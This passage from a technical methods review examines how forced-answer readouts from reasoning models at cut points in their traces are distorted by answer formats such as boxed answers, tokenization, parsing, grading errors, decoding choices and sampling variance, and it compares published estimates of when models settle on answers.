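This assumes that a letter token is the model's answer. The gap is 0.06 at the early cut, far below 0.70, and 0.19 at the late cut, well above 0.05, so a study of when an answer becomes available shouldn't treat the two readings as equal.

Rescaling also affects *log loss*, a score that penalises a low probability on the correct answer. If A is correct, the log loss on the raw probability splits into two parts:

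−ln p(A) = −ln q(A) − ln M

The first part of the raw score is 0.51 at both cuts, while the second falls from 1.20 to 0.05. The raw score therefore improves from 1.71 to 0.56, but the rescaled score stays the same. A curve of raw scores would show a large gain that came entirely from the model becoming more likely to begin its answer with a letter.

Real values of M are usually much higher than in the early example, at least when the instructions ask for a single letter. For unfinished Qwen3-14B traces written under the ordinary prompt, Carlon and colleagues report an average M of 99.5 per cent at 512 tokens and 99.1 per cent at 2,048 on GPQA Diamond, and 96.5 and 93.8 per cent on MMLU-Pro. The averages at 2,048 tokens cover only the questions on which the model was still reasoning, so they don't show that M falls along a single trace.

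Averaging can also hide differences between prefixes. An M of 93.8 per cent could mean that every prefix lost about 6 per cent of the probability to other tokens, which would hardly matter, or that one prefix in sixteen lost nearly all of it, which would make the recorded letter close to meaningless for those prefixes.

A high M also does not mean that the model will choose the correct answer. After complete gpt-oss traces at low and medium effort, the model nearly always followed the format (average M was at least 99.6 per cent), but in 21 to 36 per cent of readouts it was almost certain of a wrong letter and gave the correct option a rescaled probability below 0.0001.

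### The boxed answers of Qwen3-8B

The late fall in Qwen3-8B's accuracy is the clearest case of a format distorting a curve. Ballon and colleagues traced it to boxed answers. The instructions asked for a single letter, but Qwen3-8B used the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, common in mathematics training data, in about 27 per cent of its complete traces. The letter readout behaved very differently on those traces.

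| Qwen3-8B, complete traces | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Traces with boxed formatting | 27.4% | 27.5% |
| Readout gives "A": boxed traces | 82.2% | 68.3% |
| Readout gives "A": other traces | 16.5% | 11.4% |
| Accuracy: boxed traces | 44.2% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy: other traces | 50.8% | 71.6% |

At the end of the trace, tokens other than the answer letters held an average of 24.7 per cent of the probability on GPQA Diamond and 25.5 per cent on MMLU-Pro. If nearly all of this came from the boxed traces, the letters held only 7 to 10 per cent of the probability in those traces. The model was probably about to open a box and put its answer inside, so the readout ranked letters at a position where the model wasn't going to write one.

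Suppose a model could begin its answer by opening a box (probability 0.90), writing A (0.06) or writing D (0.02), and that inside the box it would write D with probability 0.95. The letter readout records A, although the model would very likely answer D. The leftover probability may favour A because "A" is also an English word, so its probability includes replies that begin "A planet with…". Option I in MMLU-Pro has the same problem.

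The bias appears at the last cut because M drops there. A complete trace is more likely than a 90 per cent prefix to end with a boxed result, and the model may copy the form of that result along with its content. The forcing suffix is the same at both cuts, but its effect changes with position. Without checking M, a researcher could easily take the fall in accuracy as evidence that the last tenth of the reasoning led the model to a wrong answer.

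Ballon and colleagues kept raw probabilities, and their curves show that Qwen3-8B ends with much less probability on its eventual answer than the other models do. They also attribute Qwen3-8B's unusual confidence gap between correct and wrong answers on MMLU-Pro to the boxes. Dividing by M would have removed much of this evidence of a problem.

The boxed traces may come from different kinds of question, so the 38-point accuracy gap on MMLU-Pro doesn't isolate the format's effect. A comparison with the answers models give when they finish naturally is more useful. Carlon and colleagues report those answers for the same three Qwen3 models, but they come from separate traces and, for MMLU-Pro, from 500 questions instead of all 12,032.

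| Accuracy with complete traces | GPQA Diamond: letter readout | GPQA Diamond: natural answer | MMLU-Pro: letter readout | MMLU-Pro: natural answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 55.6% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.0% | 57.9% | 61.1% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% | 76.6% | 76.8% |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B score almost the same with the letter readout as with natural answers. Qwen3-8B scores about 9 points lower on GPQA Diamond and 11 points lower on MMLU-Pro with the letter readout. This puts it below Qwen3-4B, although it scores higher than Qwen3-4B with natural answers. Ballon and colleagues relied partly on the letter-readout ranking to choose which models to treat as "stronger" in their transfer experiments, and they tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B in both directions because of it.

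The problem was rare in the other models. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B used boxes in 1.0 to 3.4 per cent of complete traces, with a similar bias towards A, and gpt-oss never used them.

One remedy is to count both ways of giving the answer:

P(y) = p(y) + p(box) · p(y | box)

Here p(box) is the probability that the model opens a box, and p(y | box) is the probability of letter y inside it. In the example with A and D, P(D) is 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.88. Alternatively, the researcher can open the box in the forcing suffix at every cut and score the letter inside it. This is simpler, but it imposes an answer format the model might not have chosen.

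### Letters with more than one spelling

Even without a box, more than one token can stand for the same letter, because many vocabularies have separate entries for "A" and for "A" with a space before it. A readout that scores only one version can choose an option that isn't the most probable overall. For example, the tokens without a space might have probabilities of 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B, while those with a space have 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B. Scoring only the tokens without a space gives A, but adding the two versions together gives B, by 0.45 to 0.35.

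Holtzman, West and colleagues described the general problem in 2021 and named it *surface form competition*. Different strings for the same concept, such as "computer" and "PC", split its probability. Lettered options reduce this competition considerably because there are far fewer ways to write "B" than to describe the answer it represents.

Ballon and colleagues scored only bare capital letters because, they explain, versions with a leading space take several tokens in all the models they tested and rarely come first in an answer. Carlon and colleagues, who used the same five models, added the probabilities of every one-token spelling of each letter, with and without a leading space. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile if any of the models has a single token for a letter with a leading space, which could be checked by encoding the strings with each model's tokenizer. The choice of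 spellings probably matters little after a blank line, where an answer naturally starts with a bare letter, and more after a suffix such as "Answer:", where a space normally follows.

The two methods also differ in how much of the distribution they are certain to include. Carlon and colleagues ran the models locally and read the logits for the entire vocabulary. Model-serving software often returns only the most probable tokens, and an earlier version of their readout included only the top 20. This is too few for complete coverage because MMLU-Pro has ten options, so two spellings of each would fill all 20 places and leave no room for a box, a line break or a word such as "The".

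An answer letter missing from the top 20 tokens has at most the probability of the twentieth token, which limits the error. If that token has a probability of 0.001, each missing spelling can add no more than 0.001 to its option. This error is harmless when one letter has a probability of 0.95 and the researcher only needs the most likely answer. It matters when several options have similarly low probabilities, as when the model is about to open an answer box. If no letter reaches the top 20, there is no answer to record.

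Missing option letters are a bigger problem for scores that use the correct option's probability. If the correct letter is missing, treating its probability as zero makes the log loss infinite, while leaving the question out removes the cases in which the model was most confidently wrong. A short list is likely to miss the correct letter in the many gpt-oss readouts that give it a probability below 0.0001. Carlon and colleagues found the same overall pattern of accuracy with the top 20 tokens as with the full vocabulary, but they based none of their main estimates on the shorter list.

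### When a program can't read the written answer

If the model writes out its answer, researchers don't have to choose which token to score, but a program has to find the answer in the text. In *My Answer is C* (2024), Wang, Ma and colleagues compared chat models' written answers with the option letter that had the highest first-token probability. The two often differed, with mismatch rates above 60 per cent in some cases. Some models would also have refused to answer, which can't be recorded by scoring only the option letters.

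In more recent tests, reasoning models' written answers match their letter probabilities much more closely, at least on average. Carlon and colleagues closed the thinking block after stored prefixes and let the models generate up to 16 tokens with greedy decoding. They counted a missing or malformed letter as a parse failure and marked it wrong. This allows a direct comparison of answer formats on the same Qwen3-14B traces for MMLU-Pro under the instruction to be concise.

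| Cut and readout | Concise instruction | No instruction | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens, letter probabilities | 63.5% | 59.7% | +3.8 (+2.1 to +5.6) |
| 512 tokens, written answer | 63.2% | 59.1% | +4.1 (+2.4 to +5.9) |
| 2,048 tokens, letter probabilities | 73.1% | 72.1% | +1.0 (−0.4 to +2.4) |
| 2,048 tokens, written answer | 73.1% | 70.9% | +2.2 (+0.7 to +3.7) |

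The answer format makes little difference at 512 tokens, but at 2,048 tokens whether the interval includes zero depends on the format. Accuracy under the concise instruction is the same with both readouts, while accuracy without an instruction is 1.2 points lower when the model has to write its answer. Some of the apparent benefit of concise reasoning at this cutoff may therefore come from tidier answers.

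Another of their experiments shows how parse failures could produce such a result. Qwen3-14B reasoned up to a fixed limit and then wrote an answer, under either the ordinary prompt or one that announced the limit. On MMLU-Pro at 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 71.3 per cent with the ordinary prompt and 71.4 per cent with the announcement. But the program could parse only 97.5 per cent of the answers with the ordinary prompt, compared with 99.5 per cent with the announcement. The announcement also included the instruction to "answer with only the final answer", which may well explain the difference in parsing.

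If a share c of the answers is readable and a share a of those is correct, accuracy is ac when unreadable answers count as wrong and a when the researcher leaves them out. The two prompts tie here when unreadable answers count as wrong. Leaving them out gives 73.1 per cent for the ordinary prompt and 71.8 per cent for the announcement, which puts the announcement about 1.4 points behind. Counting unreadable answers as wrong makes accuracy depend on formatting as well as knowledge, but leaving them out may remove the hardest questions. Reporting c at every cut shows readers how much the choice could matter.

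Large effects remain when the answer format changes. Carlon and colleagues compared completed low- or medium-effort gpt-oss traces with high-effort prefixes of the same length. The completed traces scored 14.5 to 26.3 points higher with letter probabilities and 15.5 to 25.9 points higher with written answers.

The token limit also interacts with the parser. Sixteen tokens are enough for "The answer is D", but probably not for a sentence that describes the densest planet before giving its letter. A strict parser would count that reply as a failure. A lenient parser that takes the first standalone capital letter would make a worse error on a reply that begins "A planet with five times Earth's mass", recording option A. A higher limit reduces the number of unfinished answers but leaves more room for reasoning after the cut.

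### Open-ended answers

Open-ended questions have no list of options, so lucky guesses are less common. The researcher can't calculate M in the usual way, because there is no complete list of permitted strings to sum over. A program must also decide which strings are the same answer. For example, it should grade `1/2`, `0.5` and `\frac{1}{2}` alike, and it shouldn't count a switch between them as a change in the forced answer.

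Small parsing rules can greatly affect the result. A program that reads a boxed answer only up to the first closing brace will extract 69 correctly but shorten `\frac{1}{2}` to `\frac{1`. Counting the braces prevents this error. If such errors are equally common wherever the reasoning is cut off, they only lower the accuracy curve. But a model might give whole-number guesses early and exact fractions late, and then the errors would mostly affect the late, correct answers.

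Free text needs a looser test of equality. Datta and colleagues apply a cosine threshold of 0.9 to search queries, so two queries can count as equal when their vectors are about 26 degrees apart. If each query is 20 degrees from the one before, in the same direction, every neighbouring pair counts as equal, but the first and third are 40 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.77. Comparing each query with the final one is therefore safer than comparing neighbours, which could miss a large drift along a trace.

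For mathematics, a common solution is to have another language model compare each answer with the correct one. Carlon and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for this on Omni-MATH-2, a set of 4,181 open-ended competition problems. A second, independent round of grading agreed with the first on 94 to 99 per cent of problems, depending on the model that wrote the answers. This agreement shows that the grading was consistent, but both rounds can make the same mistake. The comparison also covered only answers from complete traces, and answers forced early may be vaguer and harder to grade.

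Even a grader that makes errors at a constant rate can change the shape of a curve. Let a be the true accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and n the share of correct answers that it rejects. The measured accuracy is

a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f

If grading marks 5 per cent of wrong answers as correct and 5 per cent of correct answers as wrong, a true accuracy of 10 per cent at an early cut is measured as 14 per cent, and a true accuracy of 70 per cent at a late cut is measured as 68 per cent. The measured gain is then 54 points instead of 60, which understates how much the reasoning helped.

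On these problems, Carlon and colleagues found differences of 33.5 to 42.0 points between completed lower-effort gpt-oss answers and high-effort prefixes of the same length. A disagreement rate of a few per cent can't plausibly explain differences that large. Announcing a budget to Qwen3-14B had much smaller effects of +3.5, +2.0 and −4.1 points for three cuts, and all three intervals included zero.

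Missing grades also complicate the Qwen3-14B comparison. It began with 200 problems but kept only those where the grader had assessed both answers, leaving 170 at 512 tokens, 150 at 2,048 and 73 at 8,192. Accuracy under the ordinary prompt was 19.4, 31.3 and 30.1 per cent at these cuts. Each figure covers a different set of problems, so the lack of improvement between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens doesn't show that reasoning had stopped helping.

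Zhai and colleagues call gpt-4o-mini an external "judge", but it produces the answer itself rather than grading one. The gaps of 9 to 60 points between its results and those of the original models reflect how well another model can use the prefix, not errors in grading.

### Allowing the model to say "not yet known"

A researcher could add an option such as "E: not yet known" to the answer choices. In the scripted questions with no information, E would have been the right response at 64 tokens, and the 25 per cent accuracy would have disappeared. *Reasoning Theater* gives this option to the separate model that reads the trace, but not to the model answering the question.

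The instructions have to say when abstaining is worthwhile. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. A model with probability P of being right should answer only if

P > c / (1 + c)

With a wrong-answer penalty of c = 1/3, a blind guess among four options scores zero on average, so any real evidence makes answering worthwhile. With c = 1, the model should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. If the instructions don't state a penalty, abstention rates may differ greatly between two models with the same knowledge, or when one model's reasoning is cut at different points.

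A model may not follow the rule even when the prompt includes a penalty. Developers train models to give answers, so a model may rarely abstain by choosing E. If its reasoning is cut off mid-sentence, it may choose E because the text looks incomplete, even when it could have given the correct letter. The share of abstentions therefore depends on the model's willingness to answer as well as its knowledge.

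A low M can't replace an explicit option to abstain. In the early example, the 0.70 probability outside the letters might belong to "I don't know", a box, a different spelling or the first word of further reasoning. The researcher has to check which tokens hold that probability before interpreting it as doubt.

Abstentions also make accuracy curves depend on whether unanswered questions are counted. If the model answers 20 of 100 questions at an early cut and gets 18 right, its accuracy is 90 per cent on the questions it answered and 18 per cent on all questions. If it answers 90 at a late cut and gets 72 right, accuracy on answered questions falls to 80 per cent, while accuracy on all questions rises to 72 per cent. Running the ordinary letter readout on the same prefixes would show whether the model could have answered the 80 questions it skipped at the early cut or would only have been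 guessing.

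## Should the answer be decoded greedily, sampled or read from probabilities?

For a one-letter answer, it is usually best to read the model's probability for each letter, because the researcher can calculate from these what greedy decoding or sampling would give. Longer answers have too many possible strings to score, so researchers normally decode greedily or sample.

| Method | What the researcher records | What it estimates |
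|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The answer built from the most probable token at each step | The model's top choice, if the answer is one token long |
| Sampling at temperature T | One random answer, or each answer's share of k random answers | How often the model would give each answer at that temperature |
| Direct reading | The probability of each permitted answer | The distribution itself |

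### When answers change and probabilities don't

Suppose that a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2 at every cut, so the reasoning between cuts has no effect. Greedy decoding records A every time. If the researcher instead samples one answer per cut at temperature 1, neighbouring answers differ with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The recorded answer therefore changes between neighbouring cuts 32 per cent of the time, even though the model's distribution stays the same. For any number of options, this rate is 1 − Σ p(a)², where p(a) is the probability of answer a.

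Datta and colleagues count *transient flips*, in which the forced answer changes for one to three sentences and then changes back. They found about three per trace on multiple-choice and numeric questions. Sampling once per sentence between two answers with constant probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would produce about three by chance in a 16-sentence trace. Datta and colleagues recorded the most probable option or token on these tasks, so random draws shouldn't explain their count, but small shifts between nearly tied answers could.

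Greedy decoding is especially sensitive to such shifts. If the probabilities of A and B move from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the greedy answer flips although almost nothing has changed. A direct reading shows a change of two points. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, measure movement between cuts with the *total variation distance*:

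J = ½ Σ |pₖ₊₁(a) − pₖ(a)|, for all answers a

J is 0 in the first example and 0.02 in the second. If the probabilities reversed from 0.8/0.2 to 0.2/0.8, J would be 0.6, but a greedy series would record the same single flip. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, would not change in that reversal, because it depends on how the probability is spread and not on which answer is more likely.

### Answers that share a first token

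Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer. Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time, and its answer is 7 with probability 0.4, 12 with probability 0.3 and 15 with probability 0.3. The first digit is then 1 with probability 0.6, so greedy decoding writes 1 and ends with 12 or 15, even though 7 is more probable than either.

*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) expresses this shortcoming as a missing term. To find the most probable complete answer, a program should choose the token v that maximises

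log p(v) + V(v)

where V(v) is the log-probability of the best continuation after v. Greedy decoding sets V to zero. With the missing term, the comparison is between 0.4 × 1 for 7 and 0.6 × 0.5 for 12 or 15, and 7 wins.

Sampling doesn't have this problem. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drawing each token from its own distribution produces complete strings with exactly the probabilities the model assigns to them. Over many samples at temperature 1, about 40 per cent would therefore contain 7. A researcher with a short list of candidate answers can also calculate the probability of each one by multiplying its token probabilities, but this misses any answer that isn't on the list.

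Greedy decoding always finds an answer that has more than half of the total probability, because each of its tokens must be the most probable at its step. It is therefore more likely to miss the most probable answer at early cuts, where the probability may be split among several numbers, than near the end of a trace. Most of the numeric answers that Datta and colleagues studied were single tokens, which largely avoids the problem. The boxed answers in Zhai and colleagues' study can be longer, so some of the early greedy answers may not have been the model's most probable ones.

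### How many samples are enough?

If a researcher samples k answers from the same prefix, and an answer's true probability is p, the standard error of its observed share is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / k )

With 20 samples, the standard error of an answer's estimated probability is 0.09 when the true probability is 0.8 and 0.11 when it is 0.5. An answer with a true probability of 0.5 could easily appear in 28 to 72 per cent of the samples. Twenty samples are enough to identify an answer with a probability of 0.8, which would fall short of a majority in only about three of every 1,000 sets, but they can't detect a shift from 0.51 to 0.49. The researcher would need about 5,000 samples at each cut to reduce the standard error of that difference to one percentage point. For a one-letter answer, a single pass through the model at each cut gives the probability without any sampling error.

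Sampling error adds noise to a curve and also biases some measures. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimate the answer distribution every 16 tokens along a trace, using 16 samples each time. If the true distribution stays at 0.8/0.2, two such estimates differ by about 0.11 on average. Summing J along the trace would then show considerable movement even though the distribution hadn't changed.

The same error can make an answer appear to settle later than it does. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues treat the model as committed once one answer's share reaches a threshold (0.8 in their experiments) and stays at or above it until the end. With 16 samples, at least 13 must match at every position from then on. An answer with a constant probability of 0.9 falls short at about 7 per cent of positions. Over ten positions, it has roughly an even chance of falling short at least once, which would move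 the estimated commitment later.

### Temperature and apparent confidence

Sampled frequencies also depend on the temperature. For one-token answers, a temperature of T changes the probability of answer a to

p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T), summing over all answers b

At a temperature of 0.6, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become about 0.91 and 0.09. The chance that neighbouring samples differ falls from 32 to 16 per cent, even though the model and the prefix are the same. The same temperature adds 11 percentage points to a probability of 0.8 but less than one point to 0.51 or 0.99, so it can change the shape of a confidence curve as well as its height.

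Most samplers also discard improbable tokens. *DoubtLess* (2026) explains that top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampler applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. For Qwen3's thinking mode, the recommended values are a temperature of 0.6, a k of 20 and a p of 0.95.

These settings can make a fairly confident model look certain. Suppose A has a probability of 0.86 and B has 0.14. The temperature setting raises A's probability to just over 0.95, which is enough for top-p to discard B. All 20 samples would then be A, and a researcher who measured confidence by how often the samples agree would report 100 per cent instead of 86. With two options, this happens whenever the leading answer's original probability is above about 0.854.

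For longer answers, a lower temperature can make the most probable answer rarer. In the example with 7, 12 and 15, a temperature of 0.6 raises the probability that the first digit is 1 from 0.60 to 0.66 and lowers the probability of 7 from 0.40 to 0.34. This happens because the sampler sharpens each token's distribution separately, which makes the shared first digit of 12 and 15 more likely even though 7 is the most probable complete answer.

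Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared temperatures across several models. Higher temperatures spread probability over more answers, increased movement between positions and delayed commitment. The effect on accuracy varied by model. But they used the same temperature for the trace and for the samples taken from it, so their result doesn't separate changes in the reasoning from changes in the readout.

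### The trace is random too

Sampling several answers from one prefix measures how much the answer varies once the reasoning is fixed, but not how much it varies across the different reasoning traces the model could have written.

Let p_R be the probability of a correct forced answer after prefix R. If a researcher samples n traces for a question and m answers from each, the variance of the average is

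Var(p_R) / n + E[ p_R(1 − p_R) ] / (nm)

The first term comes from the traces and the second from the answers. Taking more answers per trace reduces only the second.

Suppose that after 512 tokens, half of the model's possible prefixes give a 0.9 chance of a correct answer and the other half give a 0.1 chance, so the true average is 0.5. The table compares three ways of estimating this average.

| Design | Standard error |
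|---|---|
| One trace, 20 sampled answers | 0.41 |
| Three traces, one direct reading of the probability from each | 0.23 |
| 20 traces, one sampled answer from each | 0.11 |

A researcher who used the first design and looked only at the 20 answers would calculate a standard error of about 0.07. That figure is correct for a claim about this particular prefix, but nearly six times too small for a claim about how the model answers the question after 512 tokens.

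Carlon and colleagues sampled three traces per question in their main comparisons and eight in their test of prompt instructions. They read every prefix deterministically, so all the randomness in their repeated measurements came from the traces. They also checked that no two sets of traces were identical, because a repeated seed could produce duplicates that look like independent evidence. They acknowledge that three traces per question give limited information about how results would vary across further samples.

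The share of a trace that can be removed without losing the correct answer can vary between traces of the same problem. Zhai and colleagues sampled three traces per problem at temperature 0.7 and forced greedy answers along each. Across MATH-500 problems with at least two correct traces, the gap between the highest and lowest removable share averaged 6 percentage points for QwQ-32B, 9 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, 20 for DeepSeek-R1 and 25 for R1-Distill-7B. They describe this variation as small. That seems fair for QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking, but a single trace from R1-Distill-7B would give a poor estimate of the removable share for a problem. The gaps might be larger if they had not excluded wrong traces.

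### Which methods have researchers used?

Most of the main studies sample the traces and then read the answers deterministically.

| Study | Traces | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | 100 per question, temperature 0.8 | Probability of each choice |
| Ballon and colleagues | Three per question | Most probable letter |
| Carlon and colleagues | Three or eight per question; temperature 0.6 for Qwen3 and 1.0 for gpt-oss | Letter probabilities, with greedy answers as a check |
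| Datta and colleagues | Temperature 0.6 | Most probable option or token; sampled search queries |
| Zhai and colleagues | Three per problem, temperature 0.7 | Greedy, up to 64 tokens |
| *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* | Eight per question, temperature 0.7 | Greedy, up to 64 tokens, after deleting parts of the trace |

None of these studies reports comparing greedy and sampled forced answers on the same unfinished prefixes. The closest evidence comes from Carlon and colleagues, whose deterministic readings of complete traces nearly always matched the model's natural answers, which were sampled. The choice of method therefore evidently matters little once a trace is complete, but this is weak evidence about early cuts, where two answers may be almost tied.

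### Letting the reasoning resume

Some researchers let the model continue reasoning from a cut and record the answer it eventually reaches. This is also a way of sampling answers from a prefix, but it measures something different. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define the distribution as

pₖ(a) = Σ p(c | q, r₁…rₖ) · p(a | q, r₁…rₖ, c), for all continuations c

where q is the question, r₁…rₖ is the prefix and c is a possible continuation of the reasoning. The sum averages over everything the model might write next, whereas a forced answer allows no further reasoning. In the pencil example, a forced answer after the first sentence may be 84, but a model that resumes its reasoning will almost certainly answer 69.

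Forced answers and resumed reasoning also produce very different accuracy curves. If the model samples the original trace and its continuations with the same settings, a prefix plus its continuation is an ordinary trace, so average accuracy should be the same at every cut, apart from sampling error. With resumed reasoning, Qwen3-14B would average about 77 per cent on MMLU-Pro wherever the cut fell, whereas its forced answers started at about 50 per cent. Because the model would have replaced whatever the cut removed, the flat curve wouldn't show that the reasoning was unnecessary.

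Individual traces can still move up or down, and Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues study these movements. Their evidence on reasoning models is thin because only one of their 16 models, a 7-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, is a reasoning model, and they limited traces to 600 tokens. The method also takes a lot of compute, since a 600-token trace has 39 measuring points, which require 624 continuations.

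Carlon and colleagues took prefixes from Qwen3-14B traces that had ended in a wrong answer, and compared forcing an immediate answer with letting the model resume its reasoning. Forced answers were correct in 20.0 to 30.1 per cent of cases, depending on the condition. When the model was allowed to reason at length first, this rose to 26.5 to 38.2 per cent, but 35.8 to 55.8 per cent of the continuations still ended in the original wrong answer.

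In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) used resumed reasoning to improve accuracy. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on problems from AIME 2024 and 2025. Each model first wrote a reasoning trace with greedy decoding, which they cut at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". The model then completed its reasoning once from each cut, and they took the most frequent final answer, or *mode*. They decoded the completions both greedily and by sampling at temperature 1.0 with a top-p of 0.95.

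The most common answer across completions was usually at least as accurate as the original trace's answer. The largest gain was 13.3 points on AIME 2024, for Light-R1-7B-DS with sampled completions, and gains on AIME 2025 reached 10 points. Sampled completions tended to help slightly more than greedy ones. However, each benchmark has 30 problems, so a 13.3-point gain is four problems. Hammoud and colleagues also compare the most common of many answers with a single answer, so part of the gain may come from giving the model more attempts.

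They report seeing no case in which the original answer was correct and the mode was wrong. But DeepScaleR-1.5B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 6.7 points with greedy completions, which requires at least two such cases.

Their mode also combines answers from different positions, so it doesn't estimate the model's distribution at any one cut. If the answers from ten cuts are six 12s followed by four 18s, the mode is 12, although the model had apparently moved to 18 by the end. The mode may be useful for choosing an answer, but it discards the sequence of answers that a forced-answer study is meant to measure.

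### Greedy traces and numerical error

Greedy decoding is riskier for a long trace than for a short answer. A model can get stuck in a loop because each repetition of a passage makes another repetition more likely. The recommended settings for Qwen3 and gpt-oss therefore use sampling. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that a greedy trace may follow an unrepresentative path and make a problem look unsolvable when sampled traces solve it. Neither objection applies to reading one letter from a fixed prefix, so researchers can sample the traces and still read the answers deterministically.

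Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical results, however. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. In a language model, this order can depend on the hardware, the software and how many requests the computer processes at once.

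These differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. Carlon and colleagues ran their Qwen3 models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 correspond to a logit difference of only 0.04, so if the logits are stored in bfloat16 and fall in that range, they may round to the same value. A small difference earlier in the calculation could then decide which answer the model gives. Rounding is very unlikely to reverse a lead of 0.99 to 0.01.

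A greedy result is guaranteed to repeat only if details such as the tokens, the arithmetic and the token limit match. If they do, a greedy continuation of a greedy trace reproduces the rest of that trace and its answer. Hammoud and colleagues' greedy completions nevertheless gave varying answers, particularly on problems the models got wrong. Numerical error is one possible reason. Another is that they rebuilt the prompt around each partial trace, which may have changed its tokens. They also gave each completion a fresh limit of 8,192 tokens, which may have let the model finish reasoning that had previously run out of space.

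A long greedy trace contains thousands of token choices, and changing any one of them can alter everything that follows, but a forced letter after a stored prefix depends on only one choice. Researchers can estimate the remaining numerical error by running the readout twice on the same stored tokens with different batch sizes and counting how many answers change at each cut.

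## Can prompt design explain why studies disagree about when a model settles on its answer?

Prompt design explains only part of the disagreement. Published estimates range from near the start of a trace to its last fifth, but they come from different models and tasks, and each study has its own rule for when an answer counts as settled. Much of the disagreement disappears once the tasks and rules match. The clearest sign of a prompt effect comes from comparing forced answers with the predictions of classifiers that use the model's internal activations and need no forcing suffix.

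### The published estimates

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, cut reasoning traces after every sentence, inserted the end-of-thinking token and had the model write its answer with greedy decoding. They report that on mathematics, models typically converge on their final answers after 60 per cent of the reasoning steps. However, the distributions they plot for R1-Distill-32B peak later, near 80 per cent for GSM8K and MATH-500 and near 90 per cent for GPQA Diamond and AIME 2024. Liu and Wang don't say which statistic the 60 per cent is. If it is an average, it could be consistent with a peak near 80 per cent, provided many traces settled early.

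The table compares this estimate with two others that also use forced answers.

| | Models | Tasks | When the answer counts as settled | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Wang | R1 distillations with 7 to 70 billion parameters; QwQ-32B | Mathematics, GPQA Diamond, factual questions | From the first cut after which the forced answer never changes | After 60 per cent of the steps, on mathematics |
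| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters; gpt-oss-20b | Multiple choice, numeric answers, search queries, tool selection | After the last change of forced answer, with brief changes smoothed out | For Qwen3-4B, the answer changes in 32 per cent of queries, and 760 tokens follow the last change |
| Zhai and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, R1-Distill-7B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K, MATH-500 | At the first cut with a correct forced answer, in correct traces only | After 8 to 39 per cent of the steps |

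Garcia seems to contradict all three. He reports that probes during generation detected early commitment to an answer in fewer than 5 per cent of cases.

### How the rule changes the date

Suppose a researcher forces an answer at five evenly spaced cuts and records B, A, B, A, A. The model's final answer is A.

| Rule | Settled at | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| First appearance of the final answer | Cut 2 | 40% |
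| Last change of answer | Cut 4 | 80% |
| First run of two equal answers | Cut 5, when the run is complete | 100% |

A researcher who dates the run from its first answer instead of its second gets cut 4. In symbols, if Aₖ is the forced answer at cut k and A* is the final answer, the three dates are

first = min{ k : Aₖ = A* }

last = min{ k : Aⱼ = A* for all j ≥ k }

run = min{ k : Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ = … = Aₖ₋ₘ₊₁ }

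where m is the required length of the run. The first date can never be later than the last one, because the final stretch of A's has to begin with an A. On the same correct trace with the same readout, the rule that Zhai and colleagues use will therefore give a date no later than the rule Liu and Wang use, provided that the last forced answer is correct too.

The run rule doesn't use the final answer, so Dynasor can apply it to stop a model early, but it can also stop the model on a wrong answer. In the series "84, 84, 69, 69, 69" from the pencil question, for example, a rule that requires a run of two would stop the model at cut 2, with 84.

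Liu and Wang tested a much stricter version that stopped the model after ten identical answers in a row. On 100 MATH-500 problems, it reduced R1-Distill-32B's accuracy from 91 to 55 per cent and its average output from 1,959 to 496 tokens. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, accuracy fell from 73.3 to 13.3 per cent. Accuracy fell only from 89.4 to 87.6 per cent on GSM8K and rose slightly on factual questions.

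On hard mathematics, ten identical answers in a row are therefore weak evidence that the model has settled, because it may fill the box with the same guess after every sentence while it is still setting up the problem. Liu and Wang also trained a small classifier on the model's activations, using the last answer change in each complete trace to label where the model should have stopped. It kept accuracy at 90 per cent on MATH-500 but saved only 17 per cent of the tokens, which is consistent with the model settling much nearer the end of the trace.

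Zhai and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler rule that didn't force answers. They stopped DeepSeek-R1's MATH-500 traces as soon as two consecutive steps mentioned the same final number. This removed 68 per cent of the words but reduced accuracy from 72.5 to 32.5 per cent, because the model often restates an intermediate result before the last calculation.

### More cuts give a later last change

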